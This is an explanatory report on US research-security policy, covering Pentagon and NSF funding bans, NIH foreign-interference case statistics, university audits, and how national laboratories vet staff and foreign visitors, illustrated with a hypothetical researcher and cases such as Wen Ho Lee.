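| Foreign funding | No automatic ban | Money in the past five years from a country of concern or a "foreign entity of concern" |
| Patents | No automatic ban | In the past five years, filing a patent on US-funded work in a country of concern, or for an entity connected to one, before filing in the United States; or sharing a patent with someone at a listed entity |
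| Affiliations | Collaborating with a listed entity on Pentagon-funded research, or using its equipment | Signs of a post at a listed entity, or papers written with its staff |

A "foreign entity of concern" includes sanctioned and terrorist organisations and anything that the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea own, control or direct. Mitigation means the Pentagon may still fund the project if the university accepts conditions. The Pentagon has already asked applicants to explain their affiliations and to take measures about their relationships with particular co-authors.

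Under the 2026 matrix, reviewers look back five years instead of ten, but they cover many more institutions because they check names against 13 federal lists, up from four. "Affiliation" includes honorary, visiting and unpaid posts, but not student places. Universities had to prepare quickly, because the Pentagon published the matrix on 9 March and the changes took effect by 8 May, according to the University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix* (2026).

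Co-authorship is the weakest of these indicators. Hogan Lovells observed that some people on long international author lists contribute very little, and Keller might never have met them. The case for counting papers is that they are public, so reviewers can check them without relying on what the applicant reports.

Keller's July post would count against her as an affiliation with a listed university, and her fee would count as money from a country of concern. The Pentagon might accept mitigation for both, but its ban on funding collaboration also covers employees of listed institutions, and she is arguably one of them. Her safest option would be to resign from the course before applying. The visiting student is a harder case. He has no post as the matrix defines it, but his work on the Pentagon project could count as prohibited collaboration if he did it on behalf of his home university.

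### The Section 1286 list

Congress created the list in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019. The version labelled fiscal 2025, which the Pentagon released in July 2026, has 130 institutions. Most are Chinese, with smaller numbers from Russia and Iran.

Many entries on the list are plainly military, such as the Air Force Early Warning Academy and the Rocket Force Engineering University. Others are large civilian universities with departments in every field, including Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Sun Yat-sen and Moscow State. The Department of War names only one part of Tsinghua University, a centre for security and strategy. The list also includes Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, one of whose officials invited the GE engineer to speak as part of Xu Yanjun's operation.

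The Pentagon says it has confirmed that the listed entities engage in activities that threaten US security, but it gives each one's name and country without saying what it did. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether Fudan is listed because of one laboratory or a university-wide policy, and Keller could not judge whether a colleague in Fudan's history department poses any risk.

The list was once mainly a warning. Since fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the Pentagon may not fund fundamental research that universities conduct in collaboration with any institution on it. Braverman and colleagues trace the restrictions to provisions in the defence authorisation acts for fiscal 2025 and 2026. In January 2026 the Pentagon also stopped making fundamental research awards to companies on its separate list of Chinese military companies, under Section 1260H of another defence act. That month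 it also set up a shared store of risk reviews so that its offices can see each other's findings. It plans yearly spot checks on some existing awards.

Pressure for the bans came largely from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, under its Republican chairman John Moolenaar. In September 2025 it identified about 1,400 papers from Pentagon-supported research, published over two years, that involved Chinese partners. More than 700 of them had partners linked to China's defence research and industry, according to the committee's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*. These partnerships were common, but the count isn't evidence that anything secret changed hands, since anyone can read a published paper. A better argument for the bans is that co-authors pick up unpublished know-how from each other.

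### NSF's plan for fiscal 2027

In a letter to researchers on 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, NSF said it would follow the Pentagon and no longer treat mitigation as sufficient for projects involving entities on US restricted-party lists. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) described the change as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban. The ban draws on 12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*.

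NSF plans to bar researchers from using its money to collaborate with a restricted entity or its employees. It would also bar senior researchers on an NSF project from holding a post at such an entity, or taking research support from it, during the award. Keller would have to give up the July course even if it had nothing to do with batteries. She could still write a paper with a Shanghai colleague on work that NSF did not fund, though Pentagon reviewers might later ask her about it. She and her university would have to certify compliance when they submit the proposal.

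NSF argues that the government has already judged these entities to be a risk, and that matching the Pentagon's approach will reduce paperwork. A clear ban spares universities from negotiating every case and treats applicants more evenly than a programme officer's private judgement would. But NSF has not defined collaboration. In *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), the law firm Steptoe asked whether the term includes joint papers, visiting scholars, shared data or even the purchase of standard laboratory tools, and whether the policy will apply to existing grants. Universities that misread the policy could face False Claims Act suits over their certifications.

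NSF intends the ban and its new grant guide to take effect during fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reported that the plan still had to go through public comment. Research organisations were still asking for changes in December. The ban may affect applicants sooner, since the University of South Alabama's *Research Security* tells staff that NSF has already begun to incorporate the restrictions.

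### One bill that failed and one that is pending

Moolenaar wants the same rule for every federal agency. His earlier SAFE Research Act would have gone further than the present bans by denying federal science funding to researchers who had worked with institutions tied to China or other adversaries in the previous five years. Joint papers and shared supervision of students would have counted, so a scientist could have lost funding over a paper that broke no rule when she wrote it. The House included the proposal in its defence bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final act that December.

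In May 2026 he and Senator Jim Banks introduced a replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), known as the SIRA Act. It would forbid anyone to use federal research money to collaborate with an entity on a restricted list or with an individual "associated with" one. The bill does not define "associated with" and has no look-back period. Collaboration would include writing papers together, exchanging data or materials, hosting visiting scholars and jointly supervising students. Choate's *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026) warned research institutions that the bill would restrict routine activities well beyond those covered by current law.

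The bill names 14 lists and adds any similar list that the president or certain cabinet members designate. Some have little to do with research, such as the list of importers and suppliers linked to Uyghur forced labour and the list of risky telecommunications equipment. A company's place on such a list is not evidence that it steals unpublished science, though the government may have good reasons to shun it.

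Agency heads could grant waivers case by case if national security required it or if a clearly defined scientific or public health purpose could not reasonably be met otherwise. They would have to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days. A waiver could protect, for example, a disease surveillance project that needs samples from a Chinese laboratory, but officials might hesitate to sign one they would have to defend to the bill's sponsors.

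In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer-Funded Research from China* (2026), Moolenaar argued that the bill would turn the administration's executive actions into law and keep American researchers from helping China with technology that has military uses. Both versions went to committee, and in October he was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

The White House budget office has proposed a broader rewrite of federal grant rules that would also restrict international collaboration. The proposal had received nearly 300,000 comments by the July deadline, according to AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026).

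### The audits of 30 universities

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had ordered 30 universities to review their ties to institutions on the Section 1286 list. The order also covered organisations associated with Confucius Institutes (Chinese-backed language and culture centres) that had reopened under other names. To remain eligible for federal research money, each university had to audit its foreign collaborations, assess whether these had exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and end the problematic ones. Their reports were due by 31 August (Department of War, 2026).

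The Pentagon did not publish the universities' names. An official told the Associated Press that they included Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins, according to ABC News' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026).

The American Council on Education, which represents college presidents, objected. Its vice president Sarah Spreitzer said the announcement implied wrongdoing without offering evidence. She said the council had helped the first Trump administration develop the original list, and that most of the council's members had since moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions. She also worried that the government would hold universities liable for partnerships that began before the list existed.

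The Pentagon announced on 19 October that all 30 universities had fully mitigated the relationships in question and that the audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions" (*Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities*, 2026). It praised seven universities for acting quickly, including Penn State, Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin.

If the total was only slightly above 80, that is fewer than three actions per university on average, and the total includes precautionary terminations involving entities that were not on the list. The Pentagon did not say how many were active research projects and how many were student exchanges or unused agreements. The press release from Moolenaar's committee, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), reported the termination of more than 80 collaborations with "Chinese entities of concern",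 although the Pentagon had not said that every action ended a collaboration or that every partner was Chinese. Moolenaar spoke of "dozens of dangerous collaborations".

The Pentagon did not claim to have found stolen research, a recruited insider or even an undisclosed tie. Ending a partnership also doesn't imply that the partnership was improper, because a university facing the loss of federal money has reason to drop a harmless agreement that it would struggle to defend in two weeks. The Pentagon can reasonably answer that it meant to reduce exposure and need not wait for a theft before asking universities to leave a risky partnership.

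The universities did the reviews themselves, starting from the agreements and affiliations they could trace. If Keller had never told her dean about Shanghai, the university would have found her July course only by looking for it.

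## How do funders and universities find ties that were not disclosed?

Funders and universities look for undisclosed ties in websites, papers and leave records. If Anna Keller kept her July course in Shanghai off every form, the host university might still put her on its website, a paper might list her Shanghai address, and her leave records would show four weeks away each summer. Funders and universities also receive tips from colleagues and the FBI, and some universities report their own staff. The funder then usually writes to the university, which investigates.

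The most complete public figures come from NIH. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 12 June 2026 NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists and had contacted institutions about 273 of them. NIH staff started 135 of those 273 cases after finding discrepancies between grant documents and published material. Institutions reported 85, and the FBI supplied the other 53.

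### Comparing forms with the public record

| Trace | What reviewers compare it with | What a mismatch may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Author's address on a paper | Posts listed on the Biographical Sketch | An unreported foreign post |
| Funders thanked in a paper | The Current and Pending (Other) Support form | An unreported grant |
| Patent filings | Inventions listed in the grant's annual report | An invention the funder did not know about |
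| A foreign university's web page | Posts and awards on the forms | A title or a talent-programme award |
| Travel and leave records | Working time promised to the grant | A second job abroad |

Funders and universities discover some undisclosed ties by chance. NSF's *Guidelines for Research Security Analytics* (2023) give the example of a programme officer who reads a new paper from a project she oversees. In the paper, the scientist thanks a foreign funding agency that the officer does not remember from the application. She checks the file, finds that the scientist did not list this funding, and consults her supervisor. She then sends her findings to NSF's research security office. She is not allowed to search for more, and she needs that office's guidance before raising the matter with the scientist.

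The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Research Security* (2026) that the Pentagon and NSF check applicants' disclosures against public and commercial data when they review proposals, while NIH and NASA do so after someone has raised a suspicion.

A checklist from NIST, the federal standards laboratory, adds scholarships, awards, professional memberships and foreign conferences to what reviewers should consider. It recommends Google Scholar, Web of Science, the US government's restricted-party lists, an Australian think tank's tracker of Chinese universities and a Canadian government list of research organisations. All of these are open to outsiders, so a university can run much the same search before a funder does.

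Universities hold travel records that funders rarely see. An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency, can subpoena them. Jennifer Springmann, who leads investigations for NSF's inspector general, said in *Statement of Jennifer A. Springmann* (2026) that some researchers had used federal money to travel abroad for work that their foreign contracts required. An investigator could find those trips in the grant's accounts.

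### How NSF checks a match

NSF also searches in bulk. In 2021 and 2022 its research security office used Scopus and Web of Science, two commercial databases of scientific papers, and the US patent office's records. Its staff compare the addresses on papers with the posts scientists declared, the funders named in papers with the support they declared, and patents with the inventions they reported. No other NSF office may run these searches, and programme staff may not base their rating of a proposal's science on security concerns.

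Suppose the search turns up a battery paper by an "Anna Keller" in Shanghai. The office must first establish that she is the Anna Keller who holds the grant. Under the guidelines, any one of these matches between the two sets of data will do:

- first name and email address;
- last name, or part of a hyphenated one, and email address;
- first and last name, plus either the department or the institution;
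- email address and department;
- a persistent identifier such as an ORCID, a number that a researcher can register and attach to all their papers.

A staff member must check the match before NSF shares it or acts on it. Until someone outside the office confirms the discrepancy, NSF calls it only a "potential inconsistency". The office then writes to the grant administrators at Keller's university. The letter must state that NSF is verifying information and that the university should take no action against her in the meantime. NSF asks for a reply within 30 days and does not contact Keller.

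If the university or the inspector general confirms the discrepancy, NSF treats it as verified. Its lawyers and grants staff may then decide what to do about the award. If they suspect fraud, they can send the case to the inspector general, and they may also share it with other agencies.

The guidelines ban searches by nationality, by citizenship or by names common in a particular country. They even ban selecting scientists who earned their doctorates in France. Staff may, however, search a whole year's awards for anyone who published with an institution in a country of concern. The ban prevents the crudest profiling, but scientists often write papers with former classmates and teachers. A search for co-authors at Chinese institutions will therefore pick out many Chinese-born scientists, even though it doesn't use names or nationality. NSF can answer that the search selects people for what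 they did, and that the agency has to look where the risk is.

NSF's newer trial system, TRUST, began with quantum research. The research security office flags concerns, and a team of five or six people from across the agency decides whether a project needs conditions. GAO found that NSF had not yet written down which risk factors count or how researchers could appeal. NSF said it wanted to learn from the trial first.

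### Where matching goes wrong

Shared names cause the most obvious errors. NSF's guidelines accept a full name plus an institution as a match, but a large university may employ two people called Wei Zhang. Chinese names are especially likely to overlap because different characters can have the same English spelling. ORCID iDs would distinguish two researchers with the same name if both had registered and used them. Otherwise, the person checking has to read the papers, compare fields and co-authors, and sometimes ask the university.

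Addresses on papers also go out of date. A journal may publish a paper a year or more after the experiments ended, and an author may have moved by then. If a chemist leaves Shanghai for Ohio in 2025, papers bearing her Shanghai address can keep appearing in 2026. Software that compares publication dates with her disclosure forms would report a second job she no longer has.

Courtesy appointments are harder to judge. Universities give visiting or honorary titles to foreign scientists who may do little in return, partly to benefit from their prestige. A researcher who accepted one by email and forgot to disclose it has still broken current rules, but the title is weak evidence of anything more serious. A web page naming her as a visiting professor does not prove that she agreed to the post.

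Lists of suspect institutions change, so software that checks a 2021 paper against a 2026 list may flag a partnership that nobody objected to when it began. A careful reviewer keeps dated copies of each list and checks whether the institution was on it at the time of the work.

Reviewers can also miss ties that exist. A foreign university can take down the page that lists its talent-programme recruits, and an archive may not have saved a copy. A government can pay through a company, a charity or a relative. The Saudi official who paid Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter sent most of the money through a relative's bank account in Lebanon, and no publication database would have shown those payments.

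Matching therefore works best against people who mention a tie in their papers but carelessly leave it off their forms. A scientist who thanks a Chinese funder in print may not have been trying to hide the tie. Matching will miss a recruited insider who never publishes with the people directing him.

### Tips and self-reports

Colleagues can see things that databases don't record. A laboratory manager may know that a professor spends half the year abroad, or that a visiting student is working on somebody else's project. The False Claims Act gives them a reason to come forward, because it lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Springmann told Congress that these suits expose misconduct that agencies may not detect through routine oversight. Colleagues can be wrong or hold grudges, so tips still need checking.

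The FBI was an important source early on. Of the 53 cases that came from the FBI, NIH raised 42 with institutions in 2018 and 2019 and only 11 since. Institutions reported 20 cases themselves in those two years and 65 afterwards, which is more than half of all cases opened since 2020. NIH counts these as "self-disclosure", which GAO explains means that an institution reported one of its researchers, not that the researcher confessed. The Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida accounts for a fifth of the self-disclosed cases.

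Some universities knew about foreign ties and did not report them. Springmann's office first investigated individual researchers, then turned to universities because it found they often knew about their professors' foreign posts and funding. It chose several universities and checked their compliance without waiting for a complaint. By June 2026, it had found that one was fully compliant and two were not fully compliant.

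Stanford agreed to pay $1.9 million to settle allegations that its proposals to several agencies left out foreign support for 12 professors. The University of Maryland agreed to pay $500,000 to settle allegations that it failed to disclose foreign support on five proposals, including gifts from the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba. According to GRC Report, the Justice Department alleges that Ohio State learned in 2019 that the leader of NASA-funded research was in the Thousand Talents programme, but did not tell NASA or NSF until 2023.

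University of Florida officials said they were unaware of a biomedical engineering professor's outside activities until January 2019, when NIH wrote to them about his possible part in a Chinese talent programme, Florida Trend reported. He had presented a company that applied AI to pathology in a YouTube video, apparently without mentioning his university job. A search for his name together with the university's could easily have missed the video.

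Springmann complained that the False Claims Act is a weaker threat to public universities, some of which argue that they are arms of their state and immune from such suits. More than half of the 30 largest recipients of federal research grants are public. Her office has considered making universities waive that immunity as a condition of NSF grants.

### The letter and the inquiry

NIH writes to the institution because the institution, not the scientist, holds the grant. In the early years of its campaign, it sent about 180 letters to more than 60 institutions, according to The Scientist's *More Scientists Dismissed for Undisclosed Foreign Ties, Says NIH*. In December 2018, an administrator emailed a tenured professor at the University of Maryland's Institute of Human Virology to tell him that one of these letters was about him. NIH had listed his ties to two Chinese universities and said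 he had received grants from Chinese agencies. It alleged that his NIH grant had supported work in China, and that both he and the university had failed to disclose all this.

The university then has to find out whether the tie was real, whether the rules at the time required the scientist to report it, and whether anyone at the university already knew. It can't answer these questions from a database, but it can collect contracts, emails, leave records and old disclosure forms, and interview the scientist. It then replies to NIH and proposes a remedy, such as correcting the forms, taking the scientist off the grant or returning money.

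If NIH staff want to terminate a grant, senior officials, including a lawyer, first review the evidence. The institution can appeal a termination to a board at NIH's parent department. NIH usually gets its money back without going to court. It has secured $39.6 million in repayments across 55 cases. The Justice Department had to settle or prosecute in only six, but those six account for $17.7 million of the total.

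The scientist's position is weaker than the university's. NIH officials told GAO that researchers could use the agency's appeals process on their own, but that none ever had. Some of GAO's interviewees said universities may put their relationship with the funder ahead of defending an employee. One said universities' internal appeals give the accused too little information to dispute the charge. A university that could lose money by defending a professor is a poor choice as her only advocate, although dealing only with the university does have advantages. It has the records, and a quiet inquiry can clear someone before any colleague hears of it.

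NSF cases can end similarly. In 2025, the agency's inspector general closed an investigation after finding that a university and a lead researcher had not accurately disclosed foreign appointments and funding. The university returned more than $347,000, and the office took no further action, according to NSF OIG's *Case Closeout Memorandum* (2025). The memo names neither the university nor the researcher.

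NSF can also suspend grants while officials are still investigating. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the agency suspended 18 grants to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, claiming that they had not disclosed enough about foreign funding. A suspension protects federal money, but it can also cut off students and staff who had no part in the disclosures.

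### Violations and job losses at NIH

The table divides the 273 NIH cases by who first raised the concern. Percentages are shares of the cases from each source.

| Outcome | NIH staff (135) | Institution (85) | FBI (53) | All (273) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one serious violation | 110 (81%) | 75 (88%) | 51 (96%) | 236 (86%) |
| Undisclosed grant support | 98 (73%) | 58 (68%) | 41 (77%) | 197 (72%) |
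| Undisclosed talent award | 50 (37%) | 41 (48%) | 49 (92%) | 140 (51%) |
| Resigned or dismissed | 47 (35%) | 46 (54%) | 29 (55%) | 122 (45%) |
| Excluded from NIH grants by the institution | 37 (27%) | 13 (15%) | 7 (13%) | 57 (21%) |
| No violation found | Not published | Not published | Not published | 10 (4%) |
| Review still open | 12 (9%) | 12 (14%) | 2 (4%) | 26 (10%) |

NIH counts a violation as serious if the scientist failed to disclose grant support, a talent award, company shares, a patent or another financial conflict of interest, whether or not the failure was intentional.

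Different sources reveal different kinds of undisclosed ties. Papers usually name the grants that funded them, which helps explain why NIH staff found so much undisclosed grant support. Papers seldom mention talent contracts, and only 37% of the cases that began with NIH staff involved one, compared with 92% of the FBI's cases. The most likely explanation is that the FBI was looking for talent-programme members in particular and had sources that NIH staff did not.

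The FBI's 96% covers only the leads that NIH thought worth taking to an institution, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of all the FBI's leads. NIH had received allegations about 448 other scientists and not contacted an institution about them. GAO analysed all 657 allegations that NIH had received by late 2024 and found that cases reported by institutions generally turned out to involve violations, while leads from the FBI and NIH staff had more mixed results. The institutions' record is not a fair test of detection either, because a university has usually looked into a case before reporting it.

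The 448 allegations can't all be counted as false alarms either, because NIH may have set some aside when the scientist had no NIH grant or the evidence was too thin to pursue. New allegations still far outnumber new cases. The edition that Valdez, Runko and colleagues published in December 2025 recorded 691 allegations and 271 cases. Six months later, NIH had 30 more allegations and two more cases.

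NIH has cleared ten scientists after full reviews. It does not say how their cases began, but at most two can have come from the FBI, because all but two of the FBI's cases involved a serious violation. The number cleared rose as NIH finished old reviews, from seven in the edition that Valdez, Runko and colleagues published in July 2025 to ten in June 2026, and it may rise further because 26 reviews are still open.

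The number of job losses has grown more slowly than it did at first. Michael Lauer counted 79 by June 2021, the journal *Science* reported 103 in 2023, and the total is now 122. These figures combine dismissals with resignations, and scientists may resign for reasons ranging from an admission of guilt to a better offer elsewhere. Scientists lost or left their jobs more often when their own institutions reported them than when NIH staff found them. Institutions may have reported the worst cases, or may have already decided to part with the scientist before they wrote to NIH.

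About three-quarters of the 273 scientists described themselves as Asian, and China was the country of concern in 89% of cases. GAO found no statistically significant difference between races in the share of cases that ended in a serious violation, and concluded that the data did not indicate discrimination in the outcomes. This is reassuring about how NIH treated people once they were under suspicion, but we can't infer from it whether NIH would have found as many undisclosed ties to another country, such as Germany, if its staff and the FBI had looked as hard for them.

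Like Lauer's earlier tally, the figures cover only people someone suspected, so they can't show how many ties went unnoticed. The cases have so far led to three criminal convictions and three civil settlements with institutions, but none of the convictions was for spying or theft.

### Tao Li and the seven-year investigation

One of the slowest known cases was that of Tao Li, a professor who worked at NSF as a programme officer from 2015 to 2017 and oversaw grants for research on hardware, software and algorithms. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Professor’s alleged role in China programmes leads to ban from US funding* (2026), NSF's inspector general concluded in a report that during that time he took part in two Chinese talent plans, which he had not disclosed.

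Separate documents on US national security concerns about Li and the plans allege that he was involved in awarding grants to at least seven scientists who had also failed to disclose their part in one of the plans, Dragon Star. This is weaker evidence against him than the inspector general's finding, because panels of outside experts assess NSF proposals and he could have been involved in an award without steering it to a friend. But a programme officer sees confidential proposals and influences which ones NSF funds, so a hidden foreign commitment matters more in that job than in most.

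A former CIA analyst said he was present when the FBI first warned NSF's leaders about Li in 2019. The inspector general began investigating because of that tip, two years after Li had left. The investigation ended, and NSF acted on it, about seven years after the FBI's briefing. Li was barred from US research funding.

The inspector general's workload may explain part of the delay. Allison Lerner, then inspector general, told Congress in October 2021 that her office had first learned of foreign talent programmes in late 2017. By then, cases involving them made up 63% of its investigative caseload, and she said the office was struggling to keep up (The Washington Times, 2021). Investigators also need better evidence than a tip, but the proof that someone joined a talent plan may be a contract held in China, where an American subpoena has no force.

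An agency can remove a person from their post before a slow investigation ends. In another case, the inspector general confirmed that an unnamed NSF programme director had failed to disclose affiliations with foreign universities. The government suspended him from all federal awards while the investigation continued, and NSF ended the agreement under which he worked there, according to NSF OIG's *Closeout Memorandum* (2022). Investigators found no evidence that the foreign universities employed him or that any foreign entity paid him while he was at NSF.

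While looking into his undisclosed foreign ties, investigators found other misconduct that, as far as the memo shows, had nothing to do with a foreign government. He had recommended action on an award in which he had a conflict of interest, and funding for someone who was offering to endorse him for membership of a professional society. The Justice Department declined to prosecute.

### What universities check themselves

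Universities do some of the checking before a funder contacts them. Most start by having an office review the outside activities that staff must report. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* lists activities that may need closer review, including research consulting, undisclosed in-kind support, and new foreign appointments or international collaborations. The university also asks researchers to consult its research security office before joining any foreign talent programme.

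A thorough reviewer would ask for the contract for Keller's July course, translated if it was in Chinese. He would look for clauses on intellectual property, secrecy or recruiting colleagues, and compare her dates in Shanghai with the time she had promised to her grants. He would also check whether Shanghai Jiao Tong University was on the government's lists. These checks all depend on Keller reporting the course.

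Visitors need separate checks because the federal disclosure forms usually don't cover them. Before Keller's doctoral student arrives from Shanghai, the university can check his home institution and scholarship sponsor against the restricted-party lists. It can also ask which equipment, software and unpublished data he will use, whether any of it needs an export licence, and whether his scholarship obliges him to report on his work. Depending on the answers, the university may give him access to one project but not another, which is often more useful than simply accepting or refusing him.

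Many universities also ask staff to register foreign work trips. The security office can then brief travellers, lend them a laptop with no research data on it and keep a record of their trips to compare with their disclosures. But registration does little to stop someone who wants to hide a trip. The GE engineer whom Xu Yanjun cultivated went to Nanjing without asking his employer, because he knew it would refuse.

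Companies now sell universities software that automates much of the searching. Digital Science's *Strengthen research security* advertises screening that identifies researchers with a second affiliation at a flagged institution and traces their hidden funding. In a testimonial, a university system's chief research security officer says that work that once took hours now takes minutes. This speed helps an office that covers thousands of researchers, but it also lets the office generate many more doubtful matches, and a person still has to review each one.

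Some estimates of how common undisclosed ties are come from firms that sell these services. Michael Shannon, a former government investigator at the risk-assessment company IPTalons, estimates that 95% of US-funded researchers have international connections and that 75–80% of those failed to report something. He thinks most of the omissions are fixable paperwork violations and 3–5% are deliberate, according to Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security*. His figures come from the company's own data, its clients may not be typical, and it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Even if his estimates are right, a university that searches thoroughly should expect to find mostly mistakes.

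Smaller universities often cannot afford a specialist office. NSF funds the SECURE Center to help them, under a provision of the CHIPS and Science Act for sharing information about research security risks. Universities run the center for one another, so a college with one part-time compliance officer can draw on the experience of institutions with a full staff. One critic has urged NSF to pause the awards while it checks whether the participants, which include the University of Washington and Texas A&M, follow the disclosure rules themselves.

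## How do national laboratories vet and watch staff and visitors?

The US Department of Energy can examine people far more closely than a college with one part-time compliance officer. It oversees 17 national laboratories and has counterintelligence officers at each. Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a branch of the department. Most of the others do mainly unclassified research. Outside scientists also visit the laboratories to use shared machines such as X-ray sources and supercomputers, which the department calls user facilities.

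### Areas, clearances and continuous vetting

| Area | Who can enter | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| General access area | Anyone, including the public | Minimal |
| Property protection area | Staff and approved visitors | For foreigners, an approved access request |
| More restricted areas, including those for classified work | Mostly cleared staff | A clearance for secrets; for foreigners, a search of government records before entry |

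Staff who handle secrets need a clearance. The Department of Energy grants an L clearance for material up to roughly the secret level, and a Q clearance for top secret material and the most sensitive weapons data. Investigators examine applicants' finances and foreign contacts and talk to people who know them. Geraldine Richmond, an under secretary of energy in the Biden administration, described her own clearance at the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025). She had to list all her investments, the countries she had visited and who paid for her travel. She also took a polygraph test, whose accuracy scientists dispute.

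The government used to reinvestigate cleared staff every five or ten years. It has been replacing this with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to changes. Security staff may now learn of an arrest or a sudden debt within days, but an American credit check will not show them a contract signed in Shanghai.

People with a clearance may also see only the secrets they need for their work, not everything at their clearance level. This rule works only if managers withdraw access when someone changes jobs. When Gregory Friedman was the department's inspector general, Lobsenz reported in *Defense Daily* on lapses in blocking access by workers who no longer had a "need to know".

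### Counterintelligence officers and travel

Paul Dabbar, who ran the department's science programmes in the first Trump administration, told the senators that local counterintelligence officers screen employees and travellers. He thought this generally worked well. Official trips to countries on the department's sensitive list need extra review, and staff must also report some private trips. Officers brief travellers on how foreign intelligence services approach scientists, and after the trip ask whom they met and what those people wanted to know.

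Staff are also vulnerable when they aren't traveling. Senator Martin Heinrich complained at the hearing that the Trump administration had just dismissed 1,800 Energy Department employees, including people with top clearances. He said financial distress was probably the leading warning sign that someone is open to recruitment. Richmond said she had recently received a letter offering her $40,000 for an hour's work.

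### The talent-programme ban and Turab Lookman

Dabbar said that when he took office, department policy let laboratory researchers work for China at the same time. In 2019 the department barred its employees and its contractors' staff from talent programmes sponsored by countries it considers a risk. The ban is stricter than the grant rules because it applies even if staff report the programme and its contract contains nothing objectionable.

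Turab Lookman, a materials physicist at Los Alamos, was indicted just before the ban. According to the indictment, he had applied to the Thousand Talents Plan and been accepted. In 2018 he denied this on a questionnaire and to both a background investigator and a counterintelligence officer. He pleaded guilty in January 2020 to lying to the officer, and prosecutors dropped the other two counts. He faced up to five years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to five years' probation and a $75,000 fine.

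Prosecutors did not charge Lookman with passing anything to China. His undisclosed tie and his lie were proven, and they are ample reason to remove someone from a weapons laboratory, but they do not show that he was a recruited insider. His case also illustrates the value of asking a direct question. A scientist who leaves a post off a form can say he misunderstood the instructions, but Lookman could hardly claim to have misunderstood a question put to him in person.

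### Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born US citizen, worked at Los Alamos on computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. In the mid-1990s American intelligence officials began to suspect that China had obtained design details of the W88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles. An Energy Department inquiry made Lee the main suspect. He had travelled to China, and in 1982 the FBI had overheard him telephoning a Livermore scientist it was investigating. The FBI never established that Lee had given China the W88 design.

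The department had Lee dismissed in March 1999, two days after the *New York Times* reported the suspected theft. Investigators discovered only afterward that he had moved large amounts of weapons code from the classified network to an unsecured one and copied it onto portable tapes. Several tapes were missing. Lee said he had made the tapes as backups and destroyed the missing ones.

In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling the data. Some counts carried a life sentence because prosecutors alleged that he meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country. None was for passing secrets to China. Lee spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. In August 2000 an FBI agent admitted that he had wrongly testified that Lee had deceived a colleague. That testimony had helped persuade the judge to refuse bail.

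The following month Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information. Prosecutors dropped the other 58, and the judge, James Parker, sentenced him to time already served. Parker apologised to him and said senior officials had "embarrassed our entire nation". In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks about him.

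Lee had committed a serious security breach, and investigators looking for a spy missed it for years. They spent years on his contacts, while the best evidence against him was on the laboratory's own network. A Justice Department review led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows found that the Energy Department had narrowed its inquiry to Lee too early, and that the FBI could have searched his office computer much sooner because he had signed a form consenting to monitoring. Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence chief at Los Alamos, said investigators had singled Lee out because he was ethnically Chinese. Bellows found no evidence of racial bias.

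### How a foreign visitor gets in

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order that took effect in March 2026, sets the current rules for foreigners' visits, longer research assignments and remote access. Suppose Anna Keller's doctoral student from Shanghai wants to test battery materials at the X-ray source at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago.

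1. A host at Argonne enters a request in the department's central database. It gives the purpose, the dates, the areas he will enter and the technology he will use.
2. Because he is Chinese, the student fills in a long questionnaire. It asks for ten years of work history without gaps, his papers and co-authors, and any money from a "country of risk" government in the past seven years, including through a talent programme. It also asks about military or intelligence service and relatives who work for such a government.
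3. Counterintelligence staff arrange an "indices check", which asks other US agencies whether they hold information about him. The department recommends allowing 45 days.
4. A US citizen with authority from the laboratory or the department approves or refuses the request. Approval lasts for at most two years.
5. The host, who must understand the work, is responsible for his conduct and for reporting anything suspicious.

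If new information about him emerges later, the laboratory has 30 days to decide whether to suspend, revoke or continue his access.

The indices check can only find people an agency already knows about. The US Army's vetting, for example, did not detect Ji Chaoqun's contacts with Xu Yanjun. The questionnaire may be more useful, because investigators can compare the answers with public records, and a deliberate lie is grounds for removal.

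For these checks, the order counts people as nationals of a country of risk if they were born there or work for an institution based there. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai therefore faces the same questionnaire as Keller's student. US citizens are exempt, even if they also hold another citizenship.

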